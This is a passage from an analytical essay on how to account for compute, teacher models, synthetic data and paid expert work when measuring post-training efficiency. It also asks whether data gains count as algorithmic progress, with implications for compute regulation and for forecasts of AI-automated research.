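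All these figures leave out the student's own pretraining, which both methods need. If the student was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, its pretraining took another 7.6 × 10^23 operations. Adding this to both methods' totals reduces the gain from 10 to 1.005, because a tenfold saving in post-training saves only half a per cent of the compute for the whole model.

### Charging for the teacher

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when distillation saves compute in pretraining, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and wrote the total cost as

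cost = training the student + a × running the teacher + b × training the teacher

Setting a and b to 0 or 1 gives four accounting methods. If a lab already has a teacher model but must run it for each student, a is 1 and b is 0. If it trains a teacher for a single student, both are 1.

When total compute included the teacher's training, the best student always had a higher prediction error than a model trained directly on text with the same total. Distillation gave lower error only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. Past that point, direct training matched distillation even when the teacher's compute was excluded. These results come from a formula fitted to pretraining runs, so the thresholds may not carry over to reasoning traces, but the dependence on b should.

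A compromise is to divide the teacher's cost among its students. In the worked example, the dataset breaks even with reinforcement learning at about 1,080 students. But when a paper comes out, nobody knows how many students the teacher will have. If other labs later use the same teacher, the measured efficiency of the first student's training improves, though nothing about that training has changed. Many teachers also serve paying customers, who should presumably bear part of the cost.

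Whether to count the compute used to train the teacher depends on the purpose of the comparison. A lab that wants a small model next month can ignore it if the teacher already exists, since that compute can't be recovered. Someone estimating how little compute a lab could have used to reach the same score without any stronger model has to count all of it.

Counting the teacher's compute matters most in forecasts of the best models because, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but doesn't by itself produce higher ones. Multiplying a frontier lab's compute by the student's tenfold gain would therefore greatly overstate the lab's effective compute.

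Some students do outperform their teachers, as Busbridge and colleagues found. A lab can also spend the compute it saved on reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, notes that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leaders later. In both cases, though, the student needs more than imitation to surpass the best existing model.

It is uncertain how much compute distillation saves, even if the teacher's compute isn't counted. Ho compared the Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers with models trained in other ways. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute for the same score on GPQA Diamond, but orders of magnitude less on MATH. Some skills also decline much faster than others as the student gets smaller. Between the 32-billion-parameter student and the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the MATH score falls from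 94.3 to 83.9 per cent and the GPQA score from 62.1 to 33.8 per cent. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold.

### What the official rules count

Regulators have had to choose a convention because some laws depend on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including data they throw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. In the worked example, if only one trace in ten were kept, counting the discarded traces would raise the compute for writing them to 7.4 × 10^21 operations and lower the gain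 to about 0.5.

Developers may leave out the compute used to train teachers and reward models, to run failed experiments, and to generate publicly available synthetic data. The last exception is practical because public synthetic text may be impossible to tell from other public text, but it would distort a measure of efficiency. If the lab in the example published its traces, a second lab could download them and report a gain of 10, while the first lab would have reported 3.6 for the same training.

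The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, takes a narrower view and leaves out discarded versions of a model because their information doesn't explicitly enter the final one. Discarded traces would be left out for the same reason, but the Commission counts them because the developer needed them to find the good ones. The Commission's reasoning is better for measuring efficiency, because a lab that repeats the procedure will have to generate the bad traces again.

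The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The guidelines are meant to identify powerful models, and compute is only a proxy for that power. An earlier article from Epoch AI warns that existing compute metrics miss distillation, synthetic data and reward models, all of which affect performance. If a rule doesn't count the teacher model's compute, a capable student model trained on the teacher's outputs can fall well below a legal threshold.

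### Failed experiments

Labs also spend compute on ideas that don't work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024. Over slightly later periods, they accounted for 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

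At those rates, a lab's total research spending is between 4.4 and 10.4 times the cost of its final runs. Applying these multiples only to the 1.16 × 10^21 operations in the example would lower the gain from 3.6 to between 0.8 and 0.35. But reinforcement learning needed experiments too, and if both methods get the same multiple, the gain is still 3.6. Failed experiments change the comparison only if one method needed more of them, and company-wide averages can't show whether one did.

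Failed filters also differ from discarded traces because, once a paper reports that a certain filter works, other labs can use it without repeating the failures. Counting the compute and labour spent on those failures makes sense when estimating what it took to discover the filter, but much less sense when estimating what it takes to use it.

### Rollouts, updates and grading

RLVR has no separate data bill, but its compute still goes on different things. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, split the total into three parts:

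total = generating rollouts + updating the model + grading

One study trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on mathematics problems and varied the share of compute used for updates, keeping total compute roughly fixed. When simple rules graded the solutions, a 3-billion-parameter model reached the highest reward with about 72 per cent of the compute used for updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model graded each step of the solutions, the best share was about 44 per cent.

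The grader is more than twice the size of the model it grades, so reading a solution takes more than twice as many operations as writing it. If the ratio of updates to rollouts had stayed the same, a grader that took 39 per cent of the total would by itself lower the update share from 72 to 44 per cent. The lower share therefore doesn't mean that a better grader reduces the need for updates. A paper that left out grading would make the two runs look almost the same.

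The experiment doesn't show which split is best in general. Wilhelm and Kao used one model family, two attempts per question and a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The best accuracy under each of the five reward systems lay between 69.8 and 71.4 per cent on 500 test problems, a spread that chance could easily produce.

The split between generating data and training on it also depends on whether compute is measured in operations or time. If a model trains once on every token it generates, updates take three quarters of the operations, because training on a token takes about six operations per parameter and generating it takes two. But generation often takes most of the time, because the model produces tokens one after another and the chips spend much of that time waiting. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning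 for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which rollouts took about 70, 85 and more than 90 per cent of the time in each training step. In their own tests, the share was 49 to 58 per cent.

Software that generates the same rollouts twice as fast saves GPU-hours but no operations. A prompt filter that skips problems the model has no hope of solving saves both, if the filter itself uses little compute. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient. For 50 of them, only gains in system speed had been measured; for 17, only reductions in the rollout work the model needed to learn; and for 12, both. For the remaining method, there was a claim but no number.

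Measuring only speed can hide slower learning. Some systems, for example, keep generating answers while the weights change, so the model trains on answers from an outdated version of itself. The survey therefore recommends plotting the GPU-hours needed to reach each level of quality, which captures gains in both speed and learning. For filters, it also recommends a control that removes the same number of prompts at random, to show whether a gain comes from the choice of prompts or only from doing less work.

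### What experts and environments cost

None of these totals includes payments to people. For an FAQ that Epoch AI published in January 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and companies that build RL environments. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare, complex software tasks reaching $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter.

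Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies, which at that price would come to several million dollars. They estimate that the data supplier Surge AI has annual revenue of close to $1 billion. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

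Barber and Denain point out that compute still costs far more than environments, citing a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. But that total covers pretraining and every experiment, while the spending on environments covers material for one part of post-training. The two costs are much closer for a single task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 of compute per training run, or $2,400 if a lab uses the task in five runs.

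Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if labs think expensive tasks are worthwhile. Its result also depends heavily on its assumptions. With 16 attempts per task, the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the compute would cost $600. Even so, both this figure and Mechanize's are of the same order as the price of the task, so an efficiency estimate that counts only compute could miss half the cost of training on it.

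Labs can sometimes replace paid work with compute. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. Commissioning that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $5 million to $49 million. SWE-rebench, a public project that automates this kind of extraction, produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 code changes. These tasks also depend on human work, but the programmers who fixed the bugs and wrote the tests did so for other reasons, and no lab's accounts include their work.

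### Can money be converted into compute?

A single total would make comparisons easier, and Denain and Wu give a formula for converting operations into dollars:

cost = operations / (peak operations per GPU-hour × utilization) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining and SFT, and less for reinforcement learning because it involves more text generation. They assume that Nvidia's H800 chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

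With a price of $2, 25 per cent utilization for SFT and 10 per cent for the rest, training the student in the example costs about $940, writing the traces $4,200 and reinforcement learning $23,600. The gain is then 25 instead of 10 when only the student's training is counted, and 4.6 instead of 3.6 when the traces are included. These differences come from converting compute into money and don't yet include any payments to experts.

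Suppose the million traces answer 10,000 problems that experts wrote for $200 each. That adds $2 million, which would buy about 9 × 10^23 operations at the SFT rate, or roughly 2,100 times the student's training. If reinforcement learning uses the same problems, the $2 million counts on both sides of the comparison and the gain falls to about 1.003. If the lab already owned the problems, the gain is still 3.6.

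The conversion rate from dollars to operations is uncertain and changes over time. The number of operations a dollar buys varies by a factor of 4.7 between the least and most favourable of Denain and Wu's assumptions for SFT. As chips get cheaper, an expert's hour at a constant wage converts to more operations, so the same dataset would appear to need more compute every year.

Prices don't reliably measure the work behind a dataset either. Barber and Denain report that an exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other labs. The tasks may be identical, and the extra money pays for keeping them from competitors. Converting compute and human work into money can still help a lab decide whether to buy more tasks or more GPU time at today's prices. For measuring technical progress over several years, it is better to report the two separately.

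### A minimal reporting standard

Wilhelm and Kao ask researchers to report the compute for rollouts, updates and grading along with the total, and Gholipour and colleagues ask for the baseline, hardware, workload and evidence of quality. Neither proposal covers teachers or paid experts. A minimal standard for comparing post-training methods could add them as follows, with the entries for the worked example on the right:

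| What to report | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Base model, test and score that both methods reach | The same 7-billion-parameter model and mathematics score |
| Compute for the final run; for reinforcement learning, also the split between rollouts, updates and grading | 4.2 × 10^20 operations for SFT; 4.2 × 10^21 for reinforcement learning, split not given |
| Compute for generating and filtering data, including discarded data | 7.4 × 10^20 operations; nothing discarded |
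| The teacher, its training compute and whether it already existed | 37 billion active parameters; 3.3 × 10^24 operations for pretraining; already existed |
| Number and compute of trial runs for each method | Not given |
| Human work: number of tasks, hours, payment, and whether the lab can reuse the tasks | 10,000 problems for $2 million, used by both methods; hours not given |
| GPU-hours and type of chip | About 470 H800 hours for SFT and 2,100 for writing the traces |
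| Gain with and without the cost of generating data | 3.6 and 10 |

Companies may refuse to disclose what they pay experts, but reporting the number of tasks and the hours of work would still help. Readers could then apply whichever accounting convention suits their question. For example, they could count the teacher's training to see what the result would have required without an existing stronger model.

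## Should better data count as algorithmic progress?

A lab with complete records of its compute, teacher models and experts would still have to decide whether to report better training data as algorithmic progress. People who disagree about this mostly agree that better data has greatly improved language models. The source of a gain hardly matters for some purposes, such as setting a legal limit on training compute, but it could matter for others, above all for predicting what happens when AI systems take over AI research.

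### Millidge's three terms

In August 2025 Beren Millidge proposed dividing AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of counting everything except compute as algorithmic progress. In his experience, better data has mattered far more than most recent changes to architectures or training methods, few of which have had a large effect. By better data he means data closer to the tasks people want models to do or, he adds cynically, to the benchmarks.

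He compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ test scores. A model trained on many exam-style questions will score higher on benchmarks than an equally able model trained on random web pages. The second model may be better at answering questions about subjects that no benchmark covers, such as the internet forums of 2008.

Most of Millidge's evidence is informal. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs much better. But Qwen3's training set is also larger, so some of the difference comes from compute, and its developers used RLVR, which Millidge counts as a major algorithmic advance. He also expects that a GPT-4-sized model trained on GPT-3's data would do much worse than GPT-4, but probably nobody has trained one. Finally, he cites the large revenues of data suppliers, which show that labs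 think data is worth buying, but not how much it improves their models. Millidge says he is relying on experience and has no detailed evidence.

He did propose testing this by training both old and new recipes on both old and new text, and he predicted that the text would matter more. In the grid that *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes, the gain was 12.0 from data and 3.7 from recipes, but the grid covered only small models and pretraining.

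Steven Byrnes gives data a similar weight in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A recent open model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about 600 times less to train. Byrnes suggests splitting the 600 into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimizations for particular hardware and 8 for better data. He chose the last three factors to fit the total, so they show that his view is consistent with the known costs, but they aren't measurements.

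Millidge thinks the balance may be shifting toward algorithms. He says that between 2022 and 2024, labs mostly added compute and better data without changing their core methods. Since then, they have made reinforcement learning work and adopted larger changes to architectures and optimizers. He still gives data some of the credit, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds at some tasks.

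### The reply that data "still counts"

A commenter on the forum LessWrong accepted most of Millidge's argument and answered, "Yep. Still counts though." On this view, AI companies repeatedly find an economically valuable skill that their models lack, build training tasks for it and include those tasks in the next large training run. They could go on doing this until AI has automated most jobs, even if the models never learn as efficiently as people do. The commenter added that AI is already speeding up this process.

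Millidge draws nearly the opposite lesson. He compares paying experts to cover each skill to building the expert systems of earlier decades, for which specialists wrote down their knowledge as rules. If labs have to do this, he thinks the models still lack something essential to general intelligence, and he now expects such AI slightly later. Dwarkesh Patel, a coauthor of the pretraining experiment, makes a related objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He thinks a company can't automate even one job by training a predefined set of skills into a model, because a worker's tasks change from day to day.

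The two sides disagree mainly about how far training on some skills improves others. The commenter cites Anthropic's Claude models, which got better at playing Pokémon, apparently without training on it. The experiments described earlier had mixed results. Training on short programming-contest problems made one agent much better at repairing large code bases, but most of the gain from training on Surge AI's programming tasks disappeared when the model ran in unfamiliar software. The commenter wanted to know what it would cost to give every major job the same treatment as mathematics and coding. That cost depends on how much the skills overlap, which outsiders can't measure without knowing what the labs trained on.

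In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress", which covers both data and algorithmic improvements. Combining them makes sense for measuring total progress, but whether someone also needs to measure each separately depends on what they want to use the measurement for.

### Forecasting the next few years

Suppose software becomes 10 times as efficient each year. In one scenario, better data contributes a factor of 5 and better algorithms a factor of 2, and in the other the shares are reversed. If both kinds of improvement continue, the gain over three years is 1,000-fold in either scenario. If data improvements stop, the gain is 8-fold in the first scenario and 125-fold in the second.

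Some data improvements will run out. As Patel and his coauthor note, developers can filter a fixed collection of web text only so far. Graded tasks don't come from a fixed stock, but according to Kourabi and Patel, developers must build most of them from scratch, which takes a lot of labour. Some algorithmic improvements run out too. Developers could correct the balance between model size and training text only once, and Byrnes argues that optimizations for a given set of chips always reach a ceiling. A forecaster therefore needs finer categories than "data" and "algorithms", such as web filtering, expert-built tasks and hardware optimization.

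The split may matter less over a year or two. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought that better RL environments would continue the trend in capabilities and probably wouldn't exceed it. He disagreed with people who expected a jump once labs replaced their poor environments with good ones. He thought better environments had already produced a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, and that if labs moved more staff to environments, they would take them from other work that was nearly as useful.

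Greenblatt also describes progress that is hard to classify, in which developers learn what makes an environment good and so get better environments for the same money. He calls this algorithmic progress in data creation, but expects it to be less useful than other algorithmic progress for models several years later. If he is right, labs have to renew their data improvements more often, and forecasts should assume these improvements become outdated sooner. How much sooner is unknown, because there are no public figures on how quickly environments become obsolete.

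### How quickly can rivals catch up?

Published ideas spread easily. For example, the Muon optimizer was a contribution to the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible (METR, 2026). Developers have since used Muon to train large models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

A private dataset can be much harder to match. A commenter on Byrnes's post found that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached a given score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 needed. The commenter saw no algorithm in the Gopher paper that would explain this. Byrnes suggests that the difference might come from books. Gopher's training collection contained 2.1 terabytes of them, about 20 times as much as the public collection used to train the other two, presumably because Google had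 scanned so many. He concedes that undisclosed methods or better tuning could explain the difference equally well. If the books were responsible, two years of public research didn't make up for the lack of them.

RL environments fall in between. Barber and Denain report that specialized startups and older data suppliers build them for labs, so a rival with enough money can often buy something similar unless the first customer paid for exclusivity. Data from a company's own users isn't normally for sale. Kourabi and Patel say this data lets Cursor and Windsurf, which make AI coding tools, post-train competitive models without a large lab's resources.

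A rival can also use distillation to copy some of a dataset's benefit without seeing the dataset. Ho thinks this may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months.

How fast an improvement spreads depends less on whether it counts as data than on whether it is public, whether it is for sale, and whether rivals can recover it from the model's answers. A public text collection, for example, is easier to copy than a secret update rule. Only the labs know how much of their lead comes from improvements that rivals can't get in any of these ways.

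### Limits on training compute

A legal limit on training compute works only while dangerous models need more compute than the limit allows. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations and a dangerous capability now takes 10^26. The requirement will fall to the limit in about 4.2 years at a factor of 3, two years at a factor of 10, and a little over one year at a factor of 60. The calculation is the same whether the savings come from data or algorithms, so a regulator deciding when to lower the limit should count both.

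The source matters more if governments want to slow the fall. Barnett considers restrictions on research that increases general AI capabilities, and suggests officials could track researchers and interview them regularly. Officials might then catch someone who designs new optimizers but miss a company that collects office tasks and writes graders for them, unless the rules cover data work too.

It also matters whether the gains depend on scale. Developers who have to stay below a compute limit benefit less from algorithms whose gains grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites an estimate that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute grew with the frontier, but only 155 times as efficient for someone who stayed at 10^18 operations.

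Data filtering may instead be more useful at small scales. The same article cites a study in which filtering helped small training runs but hurt sufficiently large ones. In that case, better data would weaken a compute limit at small scales, where the biggest algorithmic improvements help least. It isn't clear whether this applies to post-training. RLVR seems to work badly below a certain scale, but according to the article, there is no known measurement of how its efficiency gain changes with compute.

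### When AI systems do the research

Separating data improvements from algorithmic ones could matter most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems do AI research, their discoveries make them better researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without more computing hardware. Such forecasts usually extrapolate past software progress. If much of that progress came from buying human expertise, AI systems may not be able to continue it at the same rate.

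A common way to judge whether an explosion is possible is to estimate the returns to research, r. If doubling the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates, measured in logarithms, is

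r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli's model also requires AI systems to take over research tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations.

Because r is so close to 1, even a small data share could push it below 1. If a tenth of the efficiency growth came from data improvements that AI researchers couldn't continue or replace, r would fall to 0.96, and if half did, it would fall to 0.53. The actual share is unknown, even for the figures behind this estimate. Tadepalli relies mainly on the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score, which Byrnes attributes mostly to distillation from ever-better large models. If Byrnes is right, the trend depends on those large models continuing to improve.

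**The human-quality ceiling.** Tom Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, examined this problem in September 2026 and defined a rough ceiling as the best data that developers can easily obtain from human experts or from things people have built. Most web text is below the ceiling, as is a skilled student's demonstration of how to design an experiment. Filtering removes the worst material, and hiring specialists adds material near the ceiling. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

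All these methods extract existing knowledge. To get above the ceiling, an AI system has to create something better than any example it has seen, perhaps by thinking at length about each demonstration or by inventing tasks that require better software than anyone has written. Davidson thinks this is harder but possible, since reinforcement learning on human-built tasks already produces some data of superhuman quality.

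He concludes that passing the ceiling would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it from accelerating. The argument depends on the extra difficulty being about the same at every later step. Suppose each step would otherwise take two thirds as long as the one before. These are the times in months:

| Step | No extra difficulty | Every step takes 50% longer | The delay factor grows by 50% at each step |
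|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 18 |

Davidson expects something like the third column, where progress is slower but still accelerates. In the last column, progress stops accelerating, which could happen if, for instance, checking the work becomes much harder as the work improves. Nobody has measured how the cost of better data rises above human level, so choosing between the columns is a matter of judgement. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion. He notes that data in many areas has already been approaching the ceiling, possibly without any slowdown, which would suggest a small effect. But most of that experience comes from below the ceiling, where experts could still help.

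Davidson also worries that AI systems might be worse at using methods they invent than methods they inherited. They know today's methods so well partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. If AI systems replaced the transformer, no such material would exist for its successor. They could write many examples themselves, but this would take time and compute. In this case a better algorithm would make existing data less valuable, and dividing progress into fixed shares for data and algorithms can't represent that interaction. The size of the loss depends on how much data AI systems will need to learn a new idea, and Davidson says it is unclear how much language models have improved at learning from less data.

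Greenblatt offers a reason to expect faster data progress instead. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, he observes that many past improvements to pretraining text are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. As the OpenThoughts project did in post-training, they could train models on many versions of a dataset and keep the best one, presumably with little human help.

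How much this helps depends on whether results from small runs also hold for large ones. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls this a key crux for the debate about an intelligence explosion. The evidence on filtering suggests that the best dataset in small runs may not be the best in large ones. If every promising dataset needs a large test run, compute will limit how many ideas the automated researchers can test. Greenblatt's observation also concerns choosing among existing texts, whereas Davidson's ceiling matters when no existing text is good enough.

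There is some direct evidence that AI agents can improve algorithms. METR reports that by April 2026, four recent contributions to the speedrun were credited to AI agents, though related ideas may have been in the agents' training data. The contest measures every entry against the same collection of web text, so its results provide little evidence about whether agents can create better data.

Ho raises the possibility that the most important algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, in which case a fixed supply of compute would hold back an intelligence explosion. Davidson accepts this point and says that algorithmic progress might be half as fast without growth in training compute, which would also halve r. Halving Tadepalli's estimate of r would give about 0.54.

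But Ho suggests that data may be less subject to this limit, and that better RL environments alone might be enough for an explosion. Epoch AI's article leaves open how far this is possible, since gains from better data could also depend on scale. The experiments in which more environments helped without more updates give his idea some support. However, they used small models and existing environments, and harder tasks often need longer attempts, which take more compute. A proper test would keep total compute fixed, including the compute used to build the environments, and check whether better environments still raise performance on unfamiliar tasks.

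Labs would also need AI systems that can build good environments. In 2025 Greenblatt thought AI would struggle to do this mostly on its own, and guessed that it might be around three years before it could. Models have improved a great deal since then. He expected AI to help human developers more and more before replacing them, so any acceleration would be gradual.

### From AI research to other jobs

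Even if AI systems automate AI research, they may lack the skills for other work. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* cites an account from Mechanize in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. If every profession needs thousands of such corrections, AI systems that are better at AI research won't automatically produce models that are better at accounting or nursing.

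Davidson replies that AI researchers would probably discover a learning method that needs far fewer examples. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a model trained on chess can't play Go. He calculates that with a method as efficient as human learning, 1,000 people who recorded their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience in a job. Their employers might refuse to share the recordings, since private data often protects companies from competitors. Davidson expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, and guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

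On this view, an algorithmic advance would end today's dependence on data. Davidson expects this partly because people learn from few examples, which proves that such learning is possible but doesn't show how much research it would take to reproduce it in a machine.
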